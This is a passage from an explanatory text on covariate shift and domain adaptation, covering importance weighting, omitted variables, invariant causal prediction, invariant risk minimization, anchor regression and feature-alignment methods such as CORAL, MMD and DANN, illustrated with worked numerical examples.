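All of this requires overlap, meaning that every region of covariates that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose a tenth of the target scans are overexposed but none of the source scans are. The other nine tenths of the target scans are sharp and blurred in the same proportions as before. The weighted source errors then add up to $0.9 \times 25 = 22.5$ percent, but the true target error could be anywhere from 22.5 to 32.5 percent, depending on how the model handles overexposure. Weighting cannot fix this because the source has no overexposed scans to weight. Adil and Błasiok note that if the two domains share no covariate values, the average response in the target is impossible to estimate, even when both covariate distributions are known exactly.

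Partial failures of overlap cause limited error if they are rare. Adil and Błasiok analyze a method that discards source cases whose estimated weight is above a cutoff $B$. The method estimates the average of an unknown function with values between $-1$ and 1, using exact labels of its values. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the target lies where the true ratio exceeds $B/4$, and the estimates of the two distributions are accurate enough, the final error is of order $\varepsilon$. The number of labeled cases needed is of order $B^2/\varepsilon^2$, so a higher cutoff requires more of them.

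Some methods avoid the density ratio. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (Lang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) weights the source cases so that their covariates are as close as possible to the target covariates in Wasserstein distance, which measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each target case gives its share of the total weight to the nearest source case, so a source scan that is nearest to 3 percent of the target scans gets 3 percent of the weight. This is the same as filling in each missing target response from its nearest source case. The procedure always returns an answer, because a nearest source case always exists, even when it is far away. Its guarantees still assume overlap and a response that varies smoothly with the covariates.

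### Weighting only what matters for the response

If only one of the ten covariates affects the response, the other nine only add noise to the weights. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, propose learning a short representation $\phi(X)$ from labeled source data, estimating the density ratio of $\phi(X)$ instead of $X$, and training a weighted predictor on the representation.

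The argument assumes that the representation is sufficient, meaning that the rest of $X$ provides no further information about $Y$ once we know $\phi(X)$, and that the density ratio stays between two positive limits. The weight for a value of $\phi(X)$ is then the average of the original weights over all source cases with that value. This averaging removes irrelevant variation from the weights without changing the target risk.

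They work out the gain in a model where the covariates are independent, each lies between 0 and 1, and only one affects the response. The source is uniform, and the target density of covariate $j$ is $1 + \tau_j(2x_j - 1)$, where $\tau_j$ measures its shift. For a predictor that gives every case the same probability, ordinary weighting multiplies the leading term of the excess error by $1 + \tau_j^2/3$ for each irrelevant covariate. With 20 irrelevant covariates and $\tau_j = 0.9$, the combined factor is nearly 120. Without weights, if the relevant covariate has shifted, this predictor keeps an error that no amount of source data removes.

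In experiments on six datasets, the method had the highest accuracy of four variants that differed in their use of weights and representations. On one synthetic dataset it reached 91 percent, against 82 percent with weights from the original covariates and 85 percent with no weights. Another test started from features pretrained on a large image collection. The networks had to recognize office objects in photographs from four sources, with each source in turn as the target. The method was less accurate than the unadapted model on three of the four targets. On product photos from Amazon, for instance, it reached 86 percent and the unadapted model reached 96 percent. The experiments also used tempered weights, which the theory does not cover. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that differences between photo sources do not establish covariate shift.

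The weak point is the assumption that the covariates or the representation are sufficient, meaning that they include everything that matters for the response. If a learned representation drops something that matters, $P(Y\mid \phi(X))$ can differ between the domains even though $P(Y\mid X)$ does not. The same problem can affect the original covariates if whoever collected the data left something out.

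### The omitted variable

Suppose an energy company wants to predict which households will have a high heating bill. Let $X$ be 1 for a large house, $Y$ be 1 for a high bill, and $U$ be 1 if the house is in a cold region. The company's data do not include the region. In both domains,

$$P(Y=1\mid X=1, U=0) = 0.2, \qquad P(Y=1\mid X=1, U=1) = 0.9$$

In the source, 90 percent of large houses are in cold regions, and in the target only 10 percent are. Averaging over the hidden variable gives

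$$P_s(Y=1\mid X=1) = 0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.2 = 0.83$$
$$P_t(Y=1\mid X=1) = 0.1\times 0.9 + 0.9\times 0.2 = 0.27$$

Nothing about houses, weather or heating has changed, but a model that correctly learned 83 percent in the source is now wrong by 56 percentage points. It would predict a high bill for every large house and be wrong for 73 percent of them.

No weighting on $X$ fixes this. Every large house in the source gets the same weight $w(1)$, so the weight cancels out of the proportion of large houses with high bills, which remains 83 percent. More source data and a more flexible model don't help either, since they only bring the prediction closer to 83 percent.

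Recording the region would solve the problem, because covariate shift holds for $X$ and $U$ together. Among large houses, the weights are 1/9 for cold regions and 9 for mild ones, so the weighted proportion is $0.9\times\tfrac{1}{9}\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 9\times 0.2 = 0.27$, which is the correct value. But with these weights, 1,000 large houses have an effective sample size of only about 123. Each additional covariate that affects the response makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but it can also make the weights more extreme and reduce the overlap.

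The same difficulty arises in other parts of statistics. Lang and colleagues explain that two classical assumptions can be recast as covariate shift. One is that responses are "missing at random", meaning that whether a response is missing depends only on the recorded data. The other, from causal inference, is that no hidden variable influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. Weighted prediction sets, which are meant to contain the true response at a stated rate, also depend on the covariate shift assumption.

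### How often the assumption fails

With target labels, one can separate the effects of the two kinds of shift. Suppose the scan model's target error were 40 percent instead of 25. If the weights are accurate and the domains overlap, the change in $P(X)$ accounts for the rise from 10 to 25 percent, and the remaining 15 points must come from a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a decomposition of this general sort in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, which introduced a testbed called WhyShift. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations to study natural shifts in five tabular datasets, where each row records attributes such as age, occupation and education. Changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were the most prevalent kind of shift. They also argued that existing benchmarks had implicitly focused on covariate shift, so conclusions from them may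 not hold for tabular data. Five datasets are too few to estimate how common concept shift is in general, but they give enough reason to doubt covariate shift as the default assumption for records about people.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) is broader, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas including finance, education, public policy and health care. Models that were more accurate on the source tended to be more accurate on the target too. Methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between source and target accuracy, but they did so with lower source accuracy. The size of the gap was strongly related to how much the class proportions had changed. That relation does not identify the type of shift, because $P(Y)$ can change under covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. In the heating example, the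 change in the hidden variable would also lower the overall share of high bills.

If omitted variables are the problem, richer inputs might help. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote out each row of a table as text and used a large language model to convert the text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would fill in some of what the table leaves out. They compared 22 algorithms on 7,650 source-target pairs, with 261,000 model configurations. The embeddings alone improved robustness inconsistently, but models trained on them adapted well with as few as 32 labeled target cases.

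This fits the heating example. An embedding can supply a missing variable only if the row contains some clue to it, and a house's size gives no clue to the climate. But a few dozen target labels would be enough to show that the share of high bills among large houses is far from 83 percent. Without target labels, the alternative is to look for a subset of the covariates whose relation to the response is stable.

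Image labeling is a more favorable case for covariate shift. When people label photographs, the image contains nearly everything that determines the label, so omitted variables matter little. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ImageNet-ES, a dataset built to study changes in lighting and camera settings that do not change the object categories. Even here the assumption can fail if the new conditions make images ambiguous or if annotators follow different rules, as with the staining and grading differences between hospitals. The assumption is also much less secure when the label comes from outside the image. A biopsy result or a patient's survival depends on many things that a scan does not show, so predicting it from a medical image is about as vulnerable to omitted variables as predicting it from tabular data.

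## When the response given some covariates stays the same

The heating example showed that one omitted variable can make a model fail even if it uses everything on record. Including too many variables is also a common problem, since a dataset may contain some covariates whose relation to the response is stable and others whose relation changes from place to place. If we knew which were stable, we could train on those alone and use the model in the target domain without any target labels.

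A subset $S$ of the covariates is invariant between source and target if

$$P_s(Y\mid X_S) = P_t(Y\mid X_S)$$

where $X_S$ stands for the covariates in the subset. Covariate shift is the special case in which $S$ contains all of them. For regression, it is often enough that the average response given $X_S$ stays the same. The definition for a learned representation has the same form, $P_s(Y\mid\phi(X)) = P_t(Y\mid\phi(X))$, and a subset is simply a representation that copies some covariates and drops the rest. Images need the more general version, since no single pixel has a stable meaning.

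### Why the direct causes of the response qualify

In a structural causal model, the response $Y$ has its own equation, $Y = f_Y(X_{\text{pa}}, U_Y)$, where $X_{\text{pa}}$ are its direct causes (the "parents") and $U_Y$ is noise. If we fix the causes at some value $x$, $Y$ has the distribution of $f_Y(x, U_Y)$, whatever the other equations are. A change in how the causes arise only alters how often each $x$ occurs, and a change in how $Y$ influences other variables doesn't affect $Y$ itself. So $P(Y\mid X_{\text{pa}})$ stays the same as long as $f_Y$ and the distribution of $U_Y$ do.

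This argument assumes that the noise is independent of the causes, which fails if a hidden variable influences both a cause and the response. Let $H$ be such a confounder, with

$$X = H + U_X, \qquad Y = X + H + U_Y$$

and let all the noise terms and $H$ be normal with mean 0. If $H$ and $U_X$ both have variance 1 in the source, then half of any deviation in $X$ is due to $H$ on average, so the average response at $X=x$ is $x + x/2 = 1.5x$. If the variance of $U_X$ rises to 3 in the target, only a quarter is due to $H$, and the average response is $1.25x$. The equation for $Y$ is the same in both domains and $X$ is a direct cause of it, yet $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed.

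Without hidden confounders, the direct causes are an invariant subset but often not the best one. An effect of the response is also safe to use if its own equation has not changed. Kostin and colleagues describe how to find the most accurate invariant subset when we know which equations have changed and we know the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. We start with all the covariates and remove each direct effect of $Y$ whose equation has changed, along with everything downstream of it. With hidden confounders, there may be no single best subset, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of covariates.

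A simulation in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) shows how much this knowledge can improve predictions. The response depends only on a few causes and noise. Many other covariates, the proxies, also depend on those causes but don't affect the response. The proxies increase with the causes in the source but decrease as the causes increase in the target. A model restricted to the causes had a root mean squared error of 1.02 on the target. A model that compressed all the covariates into a short summary relied mainly on the proxies, and its error was 10.03, far worse than predicting the average response every time.

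The simulation was built to produce this contrast, and the restricted model received the right covariates in advance. Javidian selects covariates by taking the Markov blanket of the response, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket is invariant in this simulation because the response has no effects. In the earlier laboratory example, the blanket would include the miscalibrated reading.

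### Invariant causal prediction

Usually nobody has a reliable causal graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the argument around: if the direct causes predict equally well everywhere, then stable prediction is evidence about which covariates are causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs labeled data from several source domains whose differences leave the equation for $Y$ alone. It has three steps:

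1. For every subset of the covariates, including the empty one, fit a model that predicts $Y$ from that subset on the pooled source data.
2. Compare the model's errors across the source domains, and reject the subset if their distributions differ by more than chance would explain, say at the 5 percent level.
3. Keep only the covariates that appear in every accepted subset.

The third step ensures that, with at least 95 percent probability, every covariate in the final list is a direct cause. The set of direct causes is itself invariant, so the test wrongly rejects it at most 5 percent of the time. Whenever the test accepts this set, the intersection can contain only direct causes. The list may still omit some or all of the direct causes.

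In the laboratory example, $X_1$ is exposure to a hazard, $Y$ is the severity of the disease and $X_2$ is a laboratory reading. If two source hospitals differ only in the calibration error of the reading, the test correctly rejects $\{X_2\}$ and $\{X_1,X_2\}$. It accepts $\{X_1\}$, but it also accepts the empty subset because severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the intersection of the accepted subsets is empty. If the average exposure and the calibration error are both 1 higher in the second hospital, the test also rejects the empty subset and accepts only $\{X_1\}$. The method therefore benefits from sources that differ in many ways.

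Kostin and colleagues note that in practice the list is often empty or contains only a few of the causes. In one of their experiments, on the activity of ten genes, the test accepted no subset, which they attribute to many unobserved variables. Computation is also a limit, because 30 covariates have more than a billion subsets.

### Invariant risk minimization

Searching through subsets is no use when the covariates are pixels. In 2019, Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization, which learns a representation instead. Writing $R_e$ for the risk in source domain $e$, the method solves

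$$\min_{\phi,\,g}\ \sum_e R_e(g\circ\phi) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad R_e(g\circ\phi) \le R_e(g'\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every } g' \text{ and every } e$$

The constraint requires a single final predictor $g$ to be the best possible for this representation in every source domain. Suppose that 90 percent of dark patches contain tumor at one hospital and 70 percent at another. A representation that outputs the shade fails, because no single probability for dark patches is best at both hospitals. A representation that outputs cell shape passes if a given shape indicates tumor with the same probability at both. The loss has to reward accurate probabilities. If it only counted wrong labels, "dark means tumor" would be the best rule on shade at both hospitals, so shade would pass too.

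Solving this problem exactly is hard, because checking the constraint requires solving an optimization problem for every source. The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty. It multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ and measures the slope of each source's risk with respect to $w$ at $w=1$. If the slope is zero, a slightly larger or smaller multiple would not reduce the risk in that source. The penalty is the sum of the squared slopes. A zero penalty is a weaker requirement than the original constraint, since a model could meet it and still be improved by changes other than rescaling its output.

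*Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows that for suitable losses the original constraint amounts to requiring the same $P(Y\mid\phi(X))$ in every source. It also shows that, under log loss, the target risk of the best source predictor on a given representation is exactly the source risk plus two terms. The first depends on how $P(Y\mid\phi(X))$ differs between source and target, and is zero when that distribution is invariant. The second measures whether the target has more cases that are hard to predict from $\phi(X)$ than the source does. Invariant risk minimization ignores the second term, so its error can rise even when the invariance is perfect, as it did with the blurred scans.

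### Four covariates and two methods that fail

Kostin and colleagues give an example in which both methods do what they were designed to do and still fail on the target. It is a simplified version of the skin cancer problem, with two causes of the response and two effects:

$$X_1 = \mu_1 + U_1, \qquad X_2 = \mu_2 + U_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y$$
$$X_3 = Y + \mu_3 + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + \mu_4 + U_4$$

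All the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ are each $t$ higher than in the source, while $\mu_4$ is unchanged.

The best linear predictor from the two causes is $X_1+X_2$, whose only error is $U_Y$, so its mean squared error is 1 for any $t$. Adding $X_4$ gives a second, equally noisy measurement of $Y$, and the average of the two has a mean squared error of 1/2 for any $t$. The source-only model also uses $X_3$ and averages three measurements, which reduces the error in the source to 1/3. In the target, the third measurement is too high by $t$, so the prediction is too high by $t/3$ and the error becomes $1/3 + t^2/9$.

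Suppose there are two labeled source domains that differ only in $\mu_1$. Once we know $X_1$, the value of $\mu_1$ gives no further information about $Y$, so each of the eight subsets that contain $X_1$ looks invariant. Any subset without $X_1$ fails the test. The intersection of the accepted subsets is $\{X_1\}$, so invariant causal prediction correctly identifies $X_1$ as a direct cause. But $X_1$ alone predicts poorly in the target, because the prediction relies on the usual source value of $X_2$, which is too low by $t$ there. The resulting error is $2 + t^2$. A subset of the direct causes need not be invariant, even though the full set is invariant here.

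Invariant risk minimization fails in a different way, by returning the source-only model. The full set of covariates satisfies its constraint because $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same in both sources, and no other representation has a lower source risk. Two related methods also return this model. V-REx penalizes differences in risk between the sources, and group DRO minimizes the risk in the worst source.

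| Covariates used | Error at $t=0$ | Error at $t=1$ | Error at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (invariant causal prediction) | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| $X_1, X_2$ (both causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_4$ (best invariant subset) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four (source-only model and invariant risk minimization) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The best invariant subset is among the eight that passed the test. The source data aren't enough to identify it, but a few target labels would help. In the table, the source-only model is the most accurate of the four when the shift is small. It beats the best invariant subset until $t$ passes about 1.2, and the two causes until about 2.4.

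### Stability across the sources may not reach the target

In this example the sources agreed about $X_3$ only because its equation had not changed between them. Kostin and colleagues state that, in general, no amount of source data can determine whether a subset of covariates is invariant between source and target. Adding sources can still expose some unstable covariates, and we can say roughly how many sources are needed.

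Suppose the hospital in the laboratory example takes two readings of the disease, $X_2 = Y + a + U_2$ and $X_3 = Y + b + U_3$, with calibration errors $a$ and $b$. Both errors are 0 in the first source, and in the second they are 1 and 2. Each reading on its own is unstable. But in the combination $2X_2 - X_3$ the calibration errors cancel in both sources, leaving $Y$ plus noise with a variance of 5. The predictor

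$$\frac{5X_1 + 2X_2 - X_3}{6}$$

has an error of 5/6 in each source, so a method that looks for stability across these sources will prefer it to $X_1$ alone, which has an error of 1. If the calibration errors are 3 and 0 in the target, the cancellation fails. The predictions are then too high by 1 on average, and the error rises to 1.83.

A third source with a different pattern of calibration errors would have ruled this combination out. With $k$ unstable readings, however, ruling out every such combination requires at least $k+1$ sources. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model, where invariant risk minimization is sure to discard the unstable features only if there are more source domains than unstable features. An image model may have hundreds of unstable features, but few datasets have hundreds of labeled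 domains. For nonlinear representations, they find that the method can fail badly on any target that is not similar enough to the sources, which is a serious problem because it is meant for dissimilar targets.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists several conditions that guarantee success when the model is also optimal in every source. One is that the sources together contain every possible combination of stable and unstable features. For the tissue slides, the training hospitals would have to supply every type of tissue in every shade of stain. The paper notes that such conditions cannot be verified with a limited number of domains. A method that encourages invariance anyway may also discard information that a good target predictor needs.

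### Stable predictors can be weak

Even if we know the correct invariant subset, we may not want to use it. The recorded causes often explain only a small part of the response, and the covariates we would have to drop may be the most informative. In the four-covariate example, using only the causes triples the error in the source domain.

Kostin and colleagues report that plain error minimization on source data often outperforms invariance-based methods on realistic benchmarks. One study they cite, *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt selected the covariates they judged to be causes of the response, then trained models in one domain and tested them in another. In all 16 tasks, models that used every available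 covariate were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one.

They also found that the causal models lost at least as much accuracy between domains as the others. This is harder to explain, because restricting a model to causal covariates is meant to trade accuracy for stability. The recorded causes may have been incomplete, so that the causal subsets were no more invariant than $\{X_1\}$ in the example above, or the shifts may have been too mild for stability to matter much. Either way, the study is good evidence that choosing covariates by causal judgment is a poor default for tabular data about people.

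Defenders of causal predictors can reply that these predictors protect against the worst case, which average performance doesn't measure. Suppose that in the four-covariate example nine targets out of ten have no shift and the tenth has $t=6$. The source-only model has an average error of 0.73 over the ten targets, lower than the 1.00 of the predictor that uses only the two causes, but its error in the tenth target is 4.33. A benchmark with only the first nine targets would show no benefit from the causal predictor.

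This is a fair point, and the right choice depends on how much harm a very bad prediction would do. But the guarantee covers only shifts that leave the equation for $Y$ unchanged, and it requires knowing all the direct causes of $Y$. Someone who has identified only some of them loses accuracy on ordinary targets and may get no protection.

### Bounded shifts

There are also options between using an unstable covariate freely and discarding it. Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, is a method for linear models and shifts of limited size. In its simplest form, it splits the squared error on the source data into two parts: the spread of the errors within each domain, and the squared average error of each domain. It then minimizes

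$$\text{spread within domains} + \gamma \times \text{squared average error by domain}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ gives less weight to covariates that make the predictions too high in one source and too low in another. The fitted model has the lowest worst-case error over shifts that are in the same directions as those among the sources and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

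Suppose the two source laboratories in the original example, with one reading per patient, have calibration errors of $+1$ and $-1$. Least squares gives the reading a weight of 1/3. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 4$, which allows for calibration errors of up to 2, lowers the weight to 1/6. The mean squared errors in the target are:

| Calibration error in the target | Least squares | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 4$ | Exposure only |
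|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.17 | 1 |

Anchor regression does best of the three when the shift is at the limit it was set for, and it still does tolerably well at twice that limit. But $\gamma$ is hard to choose, because we can't tell from source data how large the target's shift will be. The guarantee also doesn't cover shifts in directions that didn't vary in the sources, such as the change in $X_3$ in the four-covariate example.

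### When the mechanism of the response changes

Everything so far requires the equation for $Y$ to stay the same. If a new vaccine halves the risk at every level of exposure, then $P(Y\mid X_{\text{pa}})$ changes and even the full set of direct causes is no longer invariant. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, propose a way to handle this for classification. They look for a subset $S$ for which the probability of each class splits into two parts:

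$$P_e(Y=y\mid X_S=x) = \rho_y\big(x,\ \psi_e(x)\big)$$

Labeled source data are enough to learn $\rho_y$ because it is the same in every domain. $\psi_e$ may change from domain to domain, but it doesn't involve the class, so unlabeled target data are enough to estimate it. This property is called environment-label separation.

Their main example has two classes, a direct cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$. The equation for $Y$ may change in any way, but the average of $X_2$ for cases of class $y$ with $X_1 = x$ is always $g_y(x)$. Let $p(x)$ be the unknown target probability of class 1 at $X_1 = x$. The average of $X_2$ among all target cases with that value is then a mixture of the two class averages:

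$$\begin{bmatrix} \mathbb{E}_t[X_2\mid X_1=x] \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} g_1(x) & g_2(x) \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} p(x) \\ 1-p(x) \end{bmatrix}$$

The left side needs only unlabeled target data, and the matrix comes from the sources. Inverting the matrix gives

$$p(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_t[X_2\mid X_1=x] - g_2(x)}{g_1(x) - g_2(x)}$$

Suppose a blood reading averages 8 in people with the disease and 3 in those without it, among people with a certain exposure. If the average over everyone with this exposure is 4 in the source, the disease rate there is $(4-3)/(8-3)$, or 20 percent. If the average in the target is 6.5, the rate is 70 percent, and the prediction for this exposure should switch from healthy to ill. We used the same calculation under label shift to get the share of tumor patches from the share of dark ones, but here we repeat it at each value of $X_1$.

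The method still works when $Y$ has a hidden cause, unless that cause also directly affects $X_2$. With $L$ classes, the matrix has $L$ rows and the method requires $L-1$ stable effects. A heuristic version uses fewer by assuming a particular formula for the class probabilities. The predictor uses only the average of the effect, so two people with the same exposure get the same prediction even if their blood readings are very different.

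The inversion becomes unreliable when the class averages are close together. If they were 5.1 and 5.0 instead of 8 and 3, an error of 0.05 in the target average would change the estimated disease rate by 50 percentage points.

In practice, we also have to find out which effects are stable. The algorithm of Goddard and Xiang tries different choices of effects and of the subset $S$. It scores each choice by its estimated target error, plus a penalty if the average error of the model for the effects differs between sources. The estimated target error is 1 minus the average probability that the model assigns to its own predictions. This estimate is trustworthy only if the separation holds, and a wrong choice that produces confident predictions can get a good score.

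The first test of the method used simulated data in which the equation for $Y$ changed drastically between training and test domains. With two classes and one stable effect, the method averaged about 95 percent accuracy, while an ordinary neural network reached about 45 percent. Stabilized regression, which searches for invariant subsets, reached about 50 percent because it seldom found an acceptable subset and otherwise had to guess.

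The second test used real measurements from a light tunnel, a tabletop device in which light from a lamp passes through two polarizing filters to a set of sensors. The task was to predict the brightness of the lamp's green component, divided into three levels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Restricting the brightness to a low, medium or high range gave three domains. Each domain was the target in turn, with the other two as sources, and the test was repeated 1,000 times on samples of 750 measurements per domain. The neural network version of the method had the highest accuracy for all three targets. Logistic regression and an ordinary neural network reached at most about 50 percent accuracy when the target was the low or high range, and about 25 percent when it was the medium range.

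The method still requires each effect it uses to depend on the class and on its other direct causes in the same way in every domain. The light tunnel is a favorable test because the experimenters changed the lamp and left the sensors alone, which met this requirement. Suppose instead that the target laboratory's blood readings average 6.5 but are all 1 too high. The true average is then 5.5 and the true disease rate is 50 percent, but the method still gives 70 percent, because the unlabeled target data look the same as they would if the readings were correct. A related approach, for features whose distribution given the class alone is stable, has a similar requirement.

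## Aligned representations and the cases where they succeed

We can transform the covariates until source and target look alike and train a predictor on the transformed covariates, instead of searching for covariates whose relation to the response is stable. This requires only labeled source cases and unlabeled target cases.

Suppose each scan gives a single reading, and healthy and ill patients are equally common. In the source, the readings are normally distributed in each class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a mean of $-1$ for healthy patients and $+1$ for ill ones. The best rule is to predict "ill" above 0. This rule is wrong in 2.3 percent of cases, when a reading is more than two standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class. The target hospital has a new scanner that adds 3 to every reading, so its healthy patients average 2 and its ill patients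 average 4. Nearly every reading is now above 0, so the source-only model predicts "ill" for almost everyone and is wrong about 50 percent of the time.

The unlabeled readings average 0 in the source and 3 in the target. The simplest form of alignment is to subtract 3 from each target reading, which makes the two distributions coincide and brings the old rule's error back to 2.3 percent.

### The bound behind the methods

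The usual justification for alignment is the bound that appeared earlier with the impossibility theorems. Its standard form comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). For a representation $\phi$ and a model $h$ that operates on it,

$$R_t(h) \le R_s(h) + d_\phi + \lambda^*_\phi$$

Here $d_\phi$ is the divergence and $\lambda^*_\phi$ is the joint error (the lowest total error of any single rule in the two domains), both computed on $\phi(X)$ instead of $X$.

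The proof compares $h$ with the rule $h^*$ that achieves the joint error:

$$R_t(h) \le R_t(h^*) + P_t(h\neq h^*) \le R_t(h^*) + P_s(h\neq h^*) + d_\phi \le R_t(h^*) + R_s(h^*) + R_s(h) + d_\phi$$

When $h$ is wrong about a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two rules disagree, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because $d_\phi$ limits how much more often the rules can disagree in the target than in the source. The last holds because when two rules disagree, at least one must be wrong.

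In the scanner example, suppose the available rules predict "ill" when a reading is above some threshold. Before the correction, the source error is 0.023 and the divergence is 0.84, because 92 percent of source readings but only 8 percent of target readings are below 1.5. The joint error is 0.52, since a threshold that suits one scanner is wrong half the time on the other. The bound is the sum of these three terms, which is more than 1, so it is uninformative. After the correction, the divergence is 0 and the joint error is $2 \times 0.023 = 0.046$. The bound is then 0.069, and the true error is 0.023.

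Without target labels, we can estimate the source error and the divergence but not the joint error. As Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, alignment methods therefore minimize the first two together. We have to hope that the joint error is small. This is often reasonable because, for instance, a new email user will mostly agree with earlier users about what is spam.

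But the joint error depends on the representation. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, gives the first version of the bound, which applies to a fixed $\phi$, whereas alignment methods change $\phi$ throughout training. Subtracting 3 happened to lower both the divergence and the joint error, but other transformations can lower the divergence and raise the joint error.

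The bound is also too loose to serve as a numerical guarantee of the error users will see, though designers can still use it to decide what to minimize. If we estimate the divergence from a sample, we have to add a term for sampling error. With 100,000 unlabeled cases from each domain and rules of VC dimension 10, that term is still about 0.2 at 95 percent confidence. Neural networks usually have far larger VC dimensions, which makes the term larger.

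### Measuring the distance with a classifier

We can estimate how far apart the domains are by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, as in density ratio estimation. If its error on held-out cases is $\varepsilon$, the estimated distance is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) use this measure in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. For the uncorrected scanner readings, the best threshold is 1.5, which misclassifies 8 percent of cases, so the distance is about 1.7.

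A low divergence estimate may only mean that the classifier was too simple to tell source from target. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with source and target points that are mixed together. A linear classifier cannot separate them, but a nonlinear one does so fairly well. The same data can therefore count as aligned or unaligned, depending on which classifiers are allowed.

### Matching means and covariances

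Correlation alignment, or CORAL, extends the scanner correction to many features. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015) introduced it in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. Its steps are:

1. Standardize the features so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both domains.
2. Compute the covariance matrices $C_s$ and $C_t$, which record how the features vary together, and add the identity matrix to each for numerical stability.
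3. Multiply the source features by $C_s^{-1/2}$, which removes their correlations, and then by $C_t^{1/2}$, which gives them the correlations of the target.
4. Train any ordinary classifier on the transformed source cases and apply it to the target.

In the scanner example, standardizing alone is enough. Step 3 matters when the relations between features change. For example, two stain colors may rise and fall together at one laboratory and vary independently at another. Standardizing each color separately would not remove that difference.

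CORAL moves the source toward the target. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than the reverse, perhaps because the classifier then learns from the target's structure as well as the source labels. The transformation is also fast, taking less than a minute on a laptop for 795 source images and 2,817 target images with 4,096 features each.

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, turn the idea into a training objective for neural networks. Instead of transforming finished features, the network learns features whose covariances match. *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition* (2021) gives the alignment loss for $k$ features as

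$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_s - C_t\rVert_F^2$$

where the double bars mean that we square the difference between each pair of corresponding entries and add up the results. The network minimizes this loss together with its classification error on the source.

Two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ. In the scanner example, the source readings have two peaks, but a single bell curve can have the same mean and variance. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists this as a limitation but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

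### Matching kernel averages

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect differences that means and covariances miss. It uses a kernel, a function $k(z,z')$ that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice for single readings is $k(z,z') = e^{-(z-z')^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical readings and near 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(S,S')] + \mathbb{E}[k(T,T')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(S,T)]$$

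where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from the source features, and $T$ and $T'$ are independent draws from the target features. If the domains differ, cases are on average more similar to cases from their own domain than to cases from the other. In the scanner example, the average similarity is 0.52 within each domain and 0.17 between them, so the squared discrepancy is $0.52 + 0.52 - 0.34 = 0.70$. After the correction it is 0. With this kernel, only identical distributions have a discrepancy of 0. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2, as Sun and colleagues point out, minimizing MMD is similar to CORAL.

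To train a network this way, we pass a batch of source cases and a batch of target cases through it, estimate the discrepancy between their features, and minimize

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \beta\,L_{\text{distance}}$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the prediction loss on the labeled source cases and $\beta$ is the weight on alignment. Deep CORAL has the same form with a different distance.

We also have to choose which layers to align. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) builds on the observation that later layers learn more task-specific features. The method keeps the first three layers of an eight-layer image network fixed, fine-tunes the next two on the new data, and applies MMD to the last three. It combines several kernels, which helps because a very narrow kernel makes all cases look dissimilar and a very wide one makes them all look alike.

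### Adversarial training

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues doesn't use a fixed formula for the distance. It trains a classifier to find whatever differences between the domains remain, and at the same time trains the features to remove them. The model has three parts:

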